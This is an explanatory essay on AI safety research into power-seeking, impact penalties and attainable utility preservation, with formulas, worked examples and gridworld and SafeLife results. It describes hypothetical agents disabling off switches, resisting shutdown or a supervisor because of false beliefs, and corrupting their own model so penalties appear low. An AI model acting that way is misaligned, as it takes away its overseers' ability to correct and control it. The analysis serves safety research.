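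Turner's worries have since moved in this direction. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) lists competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, misuse by governments, and the concentration of wealth and power in opaque automated systems and their owners. He also worries about people turning AI models into agents and instructing them to complete large projects. He regrets spending thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking, and blames the idea that trained systems seek reward. He still thinks deliberately training a system to pursue outcomes in many situations could be a very bad idea.

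Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of a superintelligent system is the raw power it would confer, together with easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than whether it escapes human control. An AI that gained no power for itself could still tell someone how to build a weapon. Turner's ideal penalty offers little protection against this because it doesn't directly discourage an agent from making its user more powerful. The first premise also doesn't cover people's goals.

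### Does low impact prevent power gain?

If limiting power gain would prevent many catastrophes but not all, limiting impact might prevent the others, as long as it also limited power. A measure that counts every change in the agent's own abilities limits its power gain, at least for the goals on the list. Turner doubts that a measure of physical change would do so.

Turner compares such measures to tripwires. The designers hope that an agent can't seriously harm people without changing something they chose to monitor. But the agent still has a reason to gain power, so it will look for a way to do so without changing any of those things, and it isn't clear how anyone could know that no such way exists. Turner expects that an agent that pursued its goal while changing the physical world as little as possible would probably still cause a catastrophe. For example, a short message to the right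 official might change almost nothing physically until the official acts on it.

One commenter suggested that the way to minimise change might be to kill everyone and then shut down, because living people keep changing the world in unpredictable ways. This is a good objection to a measure that penalises any change. It is weaker against an inaction baseline, which compares the world with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. People would have gone on living in that case, so their deaths would count as an enormous change.

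Defining catastrophe as harm to everyone's abilities, rather than as physical change, has a different weakness. Charlie Steiner asked what a powerful agent would do if it pursued its goal while avoiding only objective catastrophes, which destroy many different agents' abilities. It would still have a reason to remove people from power, provided that it spared the abilities of other kinds of agent. Turner replied that he used the category to explain the problem and did not intend agents to optimise it.

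A reader of *Towards a New Impact Measure* raised a similar problem for measures based on the agent's abilities. A sufficiently strong search might find a plan that achieved the agent's goal very well and left its score on every auxiliary goal the same as if it had done nothing, but was still not what people wanted. A low measured impact would then mean only that the measure could not distinguish the plan from doing nothing.

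### What the limit costs a well-meaning agent

The penalty in Turner's argument makes no reference to human values, so, as Turner concedes, it would discourage an agent with good intentions from gaining power as much as any other. If people wanted one AI to ensure that the future stayed safe and reflected their values, it would need enough power to stop misaligned superintelligences that other people might build, and the penalty would probably prevent it from gaining that much.

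Turner thinks that people could still get useful work from a restrained agent. Its reward partly reflects what they want, even if it is flawed, and they can switch the agent off if they dislike what it starts to do, because it hasn't gained power over them. The penalty also discourages gaining power without forbidding it. When a reader asked whether an AI designing a better solar cell could study a materials science textbook, given that knowledge is a kind of power, he answered that it would depend on how much power the AI gained from the book compared with other plans.

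The agent may still be too limited for ambitious work. Turner expects that an agent under the ideal penalty would often be less competitive than an unrestrained one, but could keep up on tasks of limited scope, such as construction or perhaps answering questions. One answer in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* suggests instead that people save such an agent for work that reduces the risk of catastrophe. An agent that is safe only in the sense that it avoids catastrophes may do plenty of lesser harm, which might be worth accepting for that work. But Turner says the agent would lack the power to do some of it.

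Competition makes this more serious because developers who accept the penalty give up performance, which gives them a reason to weaken it or leave it out. Turner worries about a period when people can build powerful AI but can't align it. During that period, the first developer to set the limit too loosely could cause the catastrophe that everyone else's restrained agents were meant to avoid, and those agents would be too weak to stop it.

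## Why mistaken beliefs do more harm in a more powerful agent

Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture does not cover accidents caused by mistaken beliefs, such as a factory robot wrecking a working lathe because it thinks the lathe is scrap. An agent with exactly the right goal can still make this kind of mistake, and the damage depends largely on what the agent is able to do. Limiting an agent's power may therefore be useful even if its designers get the goal right.

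### False beliefs and wrong goals

Carlsmith uses an AI that trades shares to illustrate the difference between a mistaken belief and a wrong goal. If the AI loses money because it wrongly expected a price to rise, the cause is a mistaken belief rather than a wrong goal. Carlsmith compares this mistake to an employee giving a bad presentation, and acting on a wrong goal to an employee stealing from the company.

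Even a perfect match between goals doesn't rule out disaster. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Bob wants as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, who wants the same. Fred's attempts to make paperclips could still destroy existing ones or kill Bob.

Carlsmith admits to having no rigorous way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. If nobody could correct the trading AI's false belief about prices, for instance, its designers would prefer it to aim at losing money. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, uses a practical test based on the reasoning an agent writes out before it acts. If the agent planned the harmful step in that reasoning, the harm counts as a true unintended behaviour. If the agent was trying to do something harmless and, say, misidentified an item on the screen, the harm counts as a general mistake. The test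 is meant to pick out faults that greater capability alone would not fix.

Safety researchers often leave an AI's mistakes to other researchers. Lindner and colleagues consider only the side effects that would remain if designers had an oracle that found the best policy for any reward. On the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, the researcher Buck Shlegeris said that if his AI killed everyone through incompetence, that would be a problem for the people who work on capabilities. This division of labour makes sense if growing capability reduces the frequency of mistakes faster than it increases the harm each one does, but nothing guarantees that it will.

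### The worst mistake gets worse

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake with probability $p$ on each job, and the worst mistake it could make would cost $k$. Then:

$$\text{expected harm per job} \le p\,k$$

Suppose the office robot makes a serious mistake in one job out of 1,000. If it can only move things around the office, its worst mistake might be to break a $500 vase, so its expected harm is at most 50 cents per job. With the administrator's key, it could erase a customer archive worth $5 million, and at the same error rate its expected harm could be as high as $5,000 per job. Because the worst mistake is now 10,000 times as costly, the error rate would have to be 10,000 times lower, or at most one serious mistake in 10 million jobs, to bring the maximum expected harm back to 50 cents.

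It is also much harder to show that an agent is this reliable. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below $p$, testers need to see about $3/p$ jobs in a row without a serious mistake. That is 3,000 jobs for the robot without the key and 30 million for the robot with it.

The limit can greatly overstate the harm, because most mistakes are not the worst possible one. If one in 10,000 of the robot's serious mistakes erased the archive and the rest still cost $500, the expected harm with the key would be about $1 per job, which is double the earlier figure rather than 10,000 times it. But designers can rely on the lower number only if they know how the mistakes are distributed, and they have little evidence about mistakes they have never seen.

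Some safety arguments set a limit on $p$ directly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for an AI agent that writes code at a company called RobotCorp. It allows a probability of 1 in 20,000 for harms that involve no human malice. Half of this is for scheming by the agent, and the other half, 1 in 40,000, is for mistakes, which a separate safety case has to address. The expected harm from mistakes under this limit depends on $k$. If a mistake could cost up to $1 million, the expected harm is at most $25. If it could cost up to $1 billion, the expected harm is at most $25,000.

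Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats mistakes and misalignment as separate areas of risk. It considers a mistake alone unlikely to cause severe harm, except in settings such as military use and work on harmful technologies, where it suggests people could ban AI. In the model, such a ban reduces $k$ where nobody can make $p$ small enough. Finance may be another such setting. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) cites the fear that an AI could cause an economic collapse by mismanaging financial infrastructure. An ordinary software bug could cause such mismanagement.

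### More options mean more errors to select from

So far we have assumed that the robot's error rate stays the same as it gains power. But the rate may rise, because a more powerful agent has more options, and the option it rates highest tends to be one it has overrated.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the argument, which comes from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Suppose an agent's estimates are right on average for every option, and it picks the option with the highest estimate. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. If $c$ is the chosen option and $b$ is the truly best one, then:

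$$\tilde v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \tilde v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \tilde v_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the one the agent chose. The agent's estimate of $b$ is right on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the amount by which the agent overrates its choice, therefore averages at least zero.

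The size of the effect depends on the number of options. If they are all equally good and each estimate carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the agent overrates its choice by 0.85 on average among three options and by 1.54 among ten. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* extends this to larger numbers:

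$$\text{average overrating} \approx \big(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\big)^4$$

With 1,000 options, this gives 3.24. The growth is slow, and even a million options would raise the figure only to about 4.9.

Overrating options does harm when the bad ones are also the hardest to judge. If all the options are equally good, the agent is disappointed but could not have done better. Suppose the office robot knows that one familiar plan is worth 1. The administrator's key also gives it some unfamiliar plans, each of which would actually do damage worth −1, and its estimates of these are as noisy as before. An unfamiliar plan looks better than the familiar one only if the robot overestimates it by at least two standard deviations.

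| Number of options | Average overrating if all are equally good | Chance that at least one of this many harmful plans looks better than the familiar one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | Almost 100% |

Having 1,000 plans doesn't make the robot worse at judging any single plan, but it does mean the robot will almost certainly choose a harmful one. In this example, more power therefore increases $p$ as well as $k$.

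The example assumes independent errors, which makes the effect clearest, but real estimates often share an assumption. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be too high 75% of the time, and the agent will choose an overrated option. If the errors always match, the agent will choose an overrated option 50% of the time, and the average overrating is zero. Shared errors are still dangerous because comparing plans won't reveal them. For example, a robot that wrongly thinks the building is empty will misjudge every plan.

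The curse is also weaker when one option is clearly best. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. A simulation error made the original paper's figures for the overrating much too low (0.22 instead of 0.54, for example). Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

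Smith and Winkler's remedy is for the agent to start with a view of how good such options are on average and move each estimate towards it. If true values vary as much as the noise does, for example, each estimate should move halfway to the average. This removes the expected disappointment if the starting view is correct. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent's starting view may itself be false.

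Ben-Haim's alternative is to choose the option that can withstand the largest error, relative to its typical error, and still be good enough. Suppose the robot needs a plan worth at least 0.5. A familiar plan has an estimated value of 1 and a typical error of 0.1, so it would remain acceptable with an error five times the typical size. An unfamiliar plan has an estimated value of 3 and a typical error of 1, so it can withstand only 2.5 times the typical error. Under this rule, the robot should take the familiar plan. The rule needs less information than a full set of probabilities, but the robot still has to know which of its estimates are unreliable.

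### When nobody else can correct the mistake

The harm a mistake does also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a warehouse robot misreads the dates on a shipment and throws away $200 of good food an hour. If a supervisor stops it after two hours, the loss is $400. If the robot controls the locks and its own off switch, and people need two weeks to stop it, the loss is $67,200.

Carlsmith uses a similar point to explain why power-seeking is the main danger. An AI that doesn't seek power may still do serious damage, but only as much as its existing power allows. It also won't try to hold on to that power, so people should have time to fix the problem before it threatens humanity's future.

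This is a good reason to prefer agents that don't seek power, but a mistaken belief can still give such an agent a reason to resist its supervisor. A robot that cares only about customers' health, and is certain that the food is poisonous, has a reason to keep the supervisor away from the switch because it thinks the supervisor is mistaken. Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking covers only cases caused by a faulty objective, so it excludes this robot. An agent that recognized it might be wrong would have more reason to let the supervisor intervene.

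Mistaken beliefs could do harm even in an agent designed to increase people's power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes such an agent and finds that it might sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. The paper leaves open whether this would be undesirable, because the agent would refuse only when doing so increased people's total power. But a real agent would refuse when it *expected* this result. If its model of human power were wrong, it could refuse when it shouldn't, and refusing could also stop people from correcting the error.

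The paper suggests making the agent plan for its own failure by forcing it to assume there is always a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even start minimising human power. The agent would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it and to protect them in case it fails. The idea is appealing because the agent doesn't need to know which of its beliefs is wrong.

### When power helps an agent avoid mistakes

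A good counterargument to all three mechanisms is that power can give an agent information and the means to undo its mistakes. With the administrator's key, the office robot can check the calendar before it enters a meeting room, read the label on an archive before deleting it, and restore a file from a backup. A robot without the key might make mistakes more often and be unable to undo them.

Whether the extra power is worth the risk depends on how much each factor changes. Let $p_0$ and $k_0$ be the error rate and worst cost before the agent gains power, and $p_1$ and $k_1$ the same quantities afterwards. If $r$ is the share of the damage that the agent can now repair, the limit on expected harm falls when:

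$$\frac{p_1}{p_0}\times\frac{k_1}{k_0}\times(1-r) < 1$$

Suppose the key makes the worst mistake ten times as harmful, but the extra information makes mistakes a fifth as common and backups let the robot repair 60% of the damage. The expected harm from that mistake is then 0.2 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.8 times what it would be without the key, so the robot is slightly safer with it. If the mistake also destroys the backups, the key doubles the expected harm and makes the robot more dangerous.

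The benefits of more power are therefore most likely to outweigh the risks when the agent can check before it acts, when people or the agent can reverse the damage, and when the agent has reason to suspect that it is wrong. A robot that is certain an archive is worthless won't check the label, however easy that would be. Repair is also least likely to help with the most harmful mistakes, since many of them are so harmful because nobody can undo them.

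Designers can often get these benefits without giving the agent much power to act. For example, they can let it read the calendar to reduce mistakes but not change it, since that would increase the damage a mistake can do. The administrator can also keep the backups, so that people can undo an error even if the robot never realises it made one.

### How a false belief hides an impact

Mistaken beliefs affect limits on impact and limits on power differently. An agent with an impact penalty has to predict what its action will do and what would have happened under the baseline. It makes both predictions from its own imperfect model, which Naiff and Goel call the world-model problem.

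Relative reachability gave the factory robot a penalty of 0.63 for breaking the lathe. If the robot wrongly believes the lathe is already broken, it predicts a broken lathe whether it shoves the lathe or does nothing. It therefore calculates a penalty of zero, which would still be zero if the penalty were multiplied by a hundred.

The optimizer's curse also applies to an impact penalty, because an agent that subtracts the penalty from its reward will favour plans whose impact it has underestimated. If 1,000 plans had the same true impact and the agent's estimates carried standard normal noise, the lowest estimate would be 3.2 below the true impact on average. An impact penalty therefore becomes less reliable as the agent gains options, which is when people would need it most.

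More accurate prediction would help. Lindner and colleagues consider the ability to predict consequences fundamental to minimising side effects. They therefore reject keeping agents bad at prediction, even though a very good predictor may find that every movement has large effects. Naiff and Goel propose studying impact measures in models where the agent never sees the true state and receives only observations, such as camera images. The agent uses its past observations to predict what it will observe after each action, and it has to work out both the baseline and its impact from those predictions. In 2023, they found little research on this problem.

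They also warn that an agent would have a reason to tamper with its model so that harmful plans appeared to have a low impact. They think this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a false picture of its impact would let the agent pursue its goals in the real world. But an agent that plans with a model it has corrupted will plan badly, so the tampering works best if the agent can keep an accurate model for planning and a false one for calculating the penalty.

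An actual limit on power doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs in this way. If a robot's bank enforces a $100 spending limit, no false belief about prices can make the robot spend $1,000. If the archive is behind a lock that the robot can't open, it doesn't matter whether the robot thinks it's worthless. Such limits depend instead on other people's beliefs, since someone has to judge correctly what each permission allows. They can also fail if the agent persuades a person to act for it, as Naiff and Goel note.

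### Does a penalty on power have the same weakness?

If the agent itself calculates the penalty for its power gain, that penalty has much the same weakness as an impact penalty. In the office example, copying the administrator's key increased the robot's abilities by 1.4 across the four auxiliary goals. If the robot thinks the key opens only a stationery cupboard, it will calculate a gain of about zero and copy the key whenever it needs a pen.

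A broken lathe is broken whatever the robot believes, but the robot can't make plans that rely on a key if it doesn't know what the key opens. The false belief that hides the power gain therefore also prevents the robot from deliberately using that power, but only until it learns what the key opens. By then, a stepwise baseline would no longer penalise the robot for having the key, though an inaction baseline would.

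An agent can also cause accidents with power it doesn't know it has. If the robot runs a clean-up command without realising that it now has an administrator's permissions, the command could delete everyone's files instead of only the robot's own. The worst cost $k$ depends on everything the agent can actually do, but a power penalty calculated by the agent covers only what it knows it can do.

Designers could have something other than the agent check its plans. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact, and designers could do the same for power. If the agent and the classifier each overlooked one dangerous plan in 100, and their errors were independent, both would overlook only one in 10,000. But models trained on similar data may share many errors, and an agent that searches enough plans will tend to find ones the classifier misjudges. Naiff and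 Goel also warn that a model may learn to manipulate such a check.

### Would an agent with perfect beliefs ever gain power?

In the podcast with Shlegeris, Rohin Shah at first said that an agent with extremely good beliefs would always have the same power, because it could always do the same things and nothing would surprise it. He thought that average attainable utility over many goals was a pretty good formal account of power. If that agent's power never changed, better beliefs would not strengthen these penalties, because a penalty on changes in power would stop working for exactly the agents that understood the world best.

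Shah later retracted this. An agent with perfect beliefs can still do something irreversible and lose power. The factory robot's POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.5 when it breaks the lathe, even if it knows exactly what will happen. Shah said his claim applied instead to one notion of impact from Turner's writing, the change in how well someone can expect to do at their own actual goal.

Suppose a person with perfect foresight knows they will receive ten more payments of $1. After the first, they can expect nine more, so the value of their future has fallen by the dollar they just received. If the measure also counts money they already have, the total stays at ten dollars. On this reading, nothing anyone does has an impact on them, because they already expected it. Turner agreed with this reading, but added that chance could still affect even an agent that knew everything about how the world works.

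Victoria Krakovna replied that the result came from Shah's choice of baseline. He had compared each state with the one before it, and had not taken the absolute value of the change. With the stepwise baseline and an absolute value, the measure becomes:

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[V(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s,\varnothing)]\,\big|$$

Here $V$ is how well the person can expect to do after each action. If the person knows that a robot is going to burn one of the ten payments, they expect nine dollars from the start, and that expectation doesn't change from day to day. But they would expect ten dollars if the robot did nothing, so this measure still counts the lost dollar.

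Krakovna also described a bus ride on which one passenger steps on her foot and another steals her wallet. Comparing her situation after the ride with her situation before it gives the total impact on her. To find the thief's impact, she has to compare her situation after the ride with what it would have been if the thief had done nothing but the other passenger had still stepped on her foot. An impact penalty needs the second comparison, since it would make no sense to penalise an agent for everyone else's actions.

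Shah maintained that people call an event impactful when it changes what they expect, so the natural comparison is with the previous state. He didn't insist on using this account to design a penalty, and Turner too saw it as a description of when people feel affected, not a method for building agents. Krakovna's reply is more relevant to designing a penalty.

The retraction removes part of an objection Shlegeris made in the interview. He said that impact penalties were "not robust to scale" and referred to Shah's claim that they break as an agent's beliefs become more accurate. But Shlegeris also expected any AI that was still useful to find ways around its penalty, and he pointed out that designers don't have access to the internal representations an AI uses for its beliefs. Designers may therefore be unable to tell whether a low penalty reflects a harmless plan or a false belief.

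Shah suggested that designers might instead state the limit in ordinary language, telling an AI to pursue one goal without changing its ability to pursue various others. An AI with false beliefs about the world could do its best to follow that instruction and still copy the administrator's key.

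## Attainable utility preservation: one penalty for side effects and for power

Of the impact penalties tested so far, attainable utility preservation (AUP) comes closest to limiting both side effects and power, because it penalizes gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses. Turner introduced it to prevent side effects. In 2020 he revised it term by term for highly capable agents, and the resulting formula serves a different purpose.

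### The original formula

Designers who use AUP supply a reward function $R$ for the task and $n$ auxiliary reward functions, $R_1$ to $R_n$, which don't have to resemble anything they want. Before each action, the agent estimates how much the action would change what it could achieve on each auxiliary goal, and adds up the changes:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

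Each term compares the agent's best possible score on goal $i$ after action $a$ with its best possible score after a no-op. The baseline is therefore stepwise, and the penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

The size of this sum depends on how generously the designers happened to score the auxiliary goals. AUP corrects for this by dividing by the total that the agent could achieve after a no-op:

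$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

The agent's reward, $R_{\text{AUP}}$, is then the task reward $R$ minus $\lambda$ times the ratio of the penalty to the scale.

If every auxiliary reward doubled, the penalty and the scale would both double, and the agent would behave as before. The task reward $R$ is not scaled this way, so designers who double it must also double $\lambda$ to get the same behaviour. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret $\lambda$ as the designers' view of how badly they may have specified $R$. In the office example, the scale is 2.2, so the penalty would be $0.45\lambda$ for breaking the vase and $0.64\lambda$ for copying the key.

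Turner and his co-authors penalise gains in a robot's abilities as well as losses so that people remain able to correct it, even though nobody minds if a robot becomes better at what they want it to do. Suppose its designers are about to shut it down. If the robot hides somewhere in the factory, it keeps abilities that it would have lost by doing nothing, and only a penalty that counts gains discourages this.

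The comparison has to cover enough future steps, though. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. If it disables the switch immediately, it can expect $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so it can expect $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250 at the researchers' discount factor of 0.996. Their remedy is for the agent to simulate several steps of waiting after each option before comparing the two. By then, the shutdown has already happened in the simulation where the agent did nothing.

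On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked why the penalty should concern the robot's abilities, when a broken vase matters because its owner can no longer use it. Turner answered that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's, and argued that the robot's abilities are a reasonable stand-in. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing once corrected, then people's losses are limited. AUP limits both side effects and power by penalizing the absolute value of changes in the robot's abilities, so that losses and gains both count. Turner's argument needs both, because penalizing losses keeps the robot able to do the right thing, and penalizing gains helps keep people able to correct it.

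### Five gridworlds, one of them about power

The experiments in *Conservative Agency* used five gridworlds with at most a few dozen states each. In four of them the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it earned 1 for pushing a vase off a conveyor belt. The researchers subtracted 2 from its recorded performance if it caused the side effect that the gridworld was designed to test for, but the agent never saw this deduction. Each of its 30 auxiliary goals gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The penalty weight was 0.67.

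The table compares full AUP with relative reachability, an agent with no penalty, and versions of AUP that each changed one design choice.

| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids person | Leaves off switch alone | Doesn't put vase back | Doesn't block pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
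| AUP, one-step comparison | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The crate and person gridworlds test for side effects, the vase gridworld tests for offsetting, and the pallet gridworld tests for interference. Only the off-switch gridworld concerns power, and it tests only whether the agent will give up power it already has. None of the gridworlds contains anything like the administrator's key. Full AUP, which penalizes gains as well as losses, and the losses-only version got different results in only one of the five gridworlds.

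When the penalty weight $\lambda$ was greater than 1, the agent never reached its goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent's net reward for finishing is $1-\lambda$, which is negative for $\lambda$ above 1.

Five random auxiliary goals would have been enough instead of 30, even in the crate gridworld, which needed the most, and none of the five was about crates. Turner told AXRP that in 2019 he had no formal explanation for this. Informally, an agent that dies becomes worse at everything, and one that gets faster becomes better at most things, so a change in its ability at one goal often means a change in its ability at others. He said he wrote the later paper on power-seeking to find out what about the world makes this true. If this explanation is right, AUP penalizes pushing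 a crate into a corner largely because doing so reduces the agent's power.

### A larger test of side effects

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so one disturbance can spread far. The SafeLife agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. Three of the four tasks rewarded it for building grey cells in marked areas, and the fourth for removing red cells. The levels also contained fragile green patterns, which did not affect the reward.

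The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been if the level had run on its own. A perfect score was zero, and disturbing one pattern typically added about 4.

SafeLife levels have billions of possible states, so an agent could never learn how well it might do at a goal that gave each state its own random reward. The researchers instead built a single auxiliary reward from images of the game. The agent collected 100,000 images while moving at random, and a neural network learned to compress each image into one number, which served as the reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how high it could push that number and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, without ever being told anything about green cells.

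The researchers compared AUP with four other agents. Two used standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, with no penalty. A third, called Naive, lost reward for every cell that differed from its starting state. The fourth used AUP with a cruder auxiliary goal that skipped the compression network. Most agents trained on four sets of eight random levels, with several runs per set, and the researchers tested them on the same levels. The table compares AUP with PPO.

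| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build grey cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The Naive agent is an important comparison because it penalises change in the world directly. It disturbed fewer green cells than AUP but earned less reward when removing red cells and when building among many green patterns, two tasks in which the agent causes most of the change. When yellow cells kept appearing at random, it usually wandered and earned nothing.

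AUP could do more because it barely penalises changes that the agent can reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, its attainable utility in the two states differs by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. With SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, a change that takes ten steps to make or undo can alter attainable utility by at most 8.8, out of a possible 33.3. The agent can therefore move a crate and put it back later at little cost. The same leniency applies to a key that a robot can easily fetch and return.

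The SafeLife experiments did not test how AUP affects power. The score depends only on green cells, so it would not change if an agent greatly increased its abilities without disturbing any of them. The results are good evidence that AUP can reduce side effects in a game far larger than a gridworld, but they are old and come from small networks that learned a single game from scratch.

One result doesn't fit the explanation that ability at one goal tracks ability at others. Adding auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife the agent did well with one and poorly with four or eight. If each goal were a noisy measure of the same power, adding goals should have helped there too. The researchers couldn't explain the result but suggested that interpreting the networks that estimate attainable utility would help them do so.

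### From auxiliary goals to the agent's own goal

For a very capable agent, Turner worried mainly about power gain, because he had conjectured that misaligned agents cause catastrophes because they seek power. He considered AUP with a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is switched on. The ability to survive is a fairly good proxy for power, because resources and freedom from shutdown both help an agent survive. But an agent that searches hard for plans that serve its own goal without raising its measured ability to survive may find one that gives it a great deal of power over people.

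Turner's first change was to use the agent's own reward $R$ as the auxiliary goal. An agent with the goal $R$ has an incentive to gain power because power would let it do better at $R$, so he penalised gains in its ability to do better at $R$. The agent could become better at $R$ without changing its measured ability to survive, but it can't do so without changing its measured ability at $R$.

One objection is that the agent maximises $R_{\text{AUP}}$, which is $R$ minus the penalty, rather than $R$ itself, so perhaps its ability to achieve $R_{\text{AUP}}$ could increase greatly without being penalised. Turner replied that $V^*_R(s) \ge V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s)$ in every state, because subtracting a penalty can only lower the total. Limiting what the agent could achieve on $R$ therefore limits what it could achieve on $R_{\text{AUP}}$. However, the inequality only gives an upper limit, and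 the agent may start well below it. Turner acknowledged that $V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}$ could still rise until it equalled $V^*_R$, but he didn't think this mattered much.

The next change fixed a problem introduced by the first. $Q_R(s,a)$ includes the reward for the current step, so the agent was now penalized for earning reward. Turner replaced $Q_R$ in the comparison with the expected value of the next state, $\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s')]$, which lets the agent earn any amount of reward now without penalty, as long as its ability to earn reward later doesn't change. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to chase immediate reward, because the penalty no longer discourages that.

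Turner also changed the scale that the penalty is divided by. The old scale, $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$, grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the penalty shrank just when it was most needed. He thought that small gains near the maximum achievable are the most worrying. An agent might go from half of what is achievable to 90% by being useful to its designers, but going from 90% to 99% probably means taking power from people. The new scale is $V^*_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)$, which is how much the agent loses by waiting one step. If it loses nothing by waiting, then doing nothing is optimal and the agent does nothing.

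The choice of scale makes a large difference in the three-state factory. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the master key raises the robot's prospects from 18 to 20, and the penalty is $0.12\lambda$ on the old scale and $1.11\lambda$ on the new one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty on the old scale is only $0.01\lambda$ because the robot's total prospects are much larger, while the penalty on the new scale is $1.01\lambda$.

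Finally, Turner stopped penalising losses. He reasoned that there were no longer any auxiliary goals to protect, and that the agent has its own reasons not to become worse at $R$. Many of the modest plans that designers want also lower the agent's prospects slightly. It might use up an opportunity that comes only once, for example, or choose a route that isn't the best one. The reward became:

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s')] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'')],\ 0\big)}{V^*_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

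Here $s'$ is the state after action $a$, and $s''$ is the state after a no-op.

The next table applies the four changes to the factory robot in turn, with a discount factor of 0.9. It also adds a mishap in which the robot wrecks its own trolley and can never deliver anything again. Each number is the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$.

| Action | Own goal replaces auxiliary goals | Immediate reward dropped | New scale | Only increases count |
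|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver by the long way | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shove the lathe aside, breaking it | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Take the master key | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Wreck the trolley | 1.00 | 1.11 | 10 | 0 |

The last version of the formula limits the robot's power rather than its side effects. It discourages the robot from breaking the lathe only because breaking it clears a shorter route and makes the robot better at deliveries. If the lathe stood in a corner, the robot could smash it without penalty, whereas the original formula would have penalised this if any auxiliary goal required the lathe. The last version also gives no penalty for wrecking the trolley, although this leaves the robot unable to do anything for its owners.

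It also limits power in a narrower sense than before, because it measures how well the agent could achieve its own goal rather than many different goals. Suppose the delivery robot comes across a password for the payroll system. If the password can't help it deliver parts, the robot's measured gain is zero. Turner reasons that the robot has no motive to use the password, which may well be true as long as its goal and beliefs don't change. But the robot could still use the password by mistake, and would still have the password if someone later gave it a different goal.

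Turner tested the last version in the off-switch gridworld. With the original formula and the one-step comparison, the agent disabled the switch at every penalty weight up to 1. With the last version, it did so only at weights up to 0.125. Under the original formula, the agent received almost no penalty for disabling the switch. Its only large penalty came from reaching the goal, which ended the episode, so it left the switch alone only when the weight was too high for it to finish any task. The last version does not penalize finishing. It penalizes the agent on the way to the goal for following the best plan for $R$ instead of waiting, and over several steps these penalties can outweigh a reward of 1 even when the weight is small.

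In that gridworld the agent can't both accept shutdown and reach the goal, so the check can't show whether the agent would still be useful. Turner left open whether the last version would lead to suitably mild plans in richer environments. In Turner's thesis two years later, AUP is again a penalty on changes in the ability to complete auxiliary tasks.

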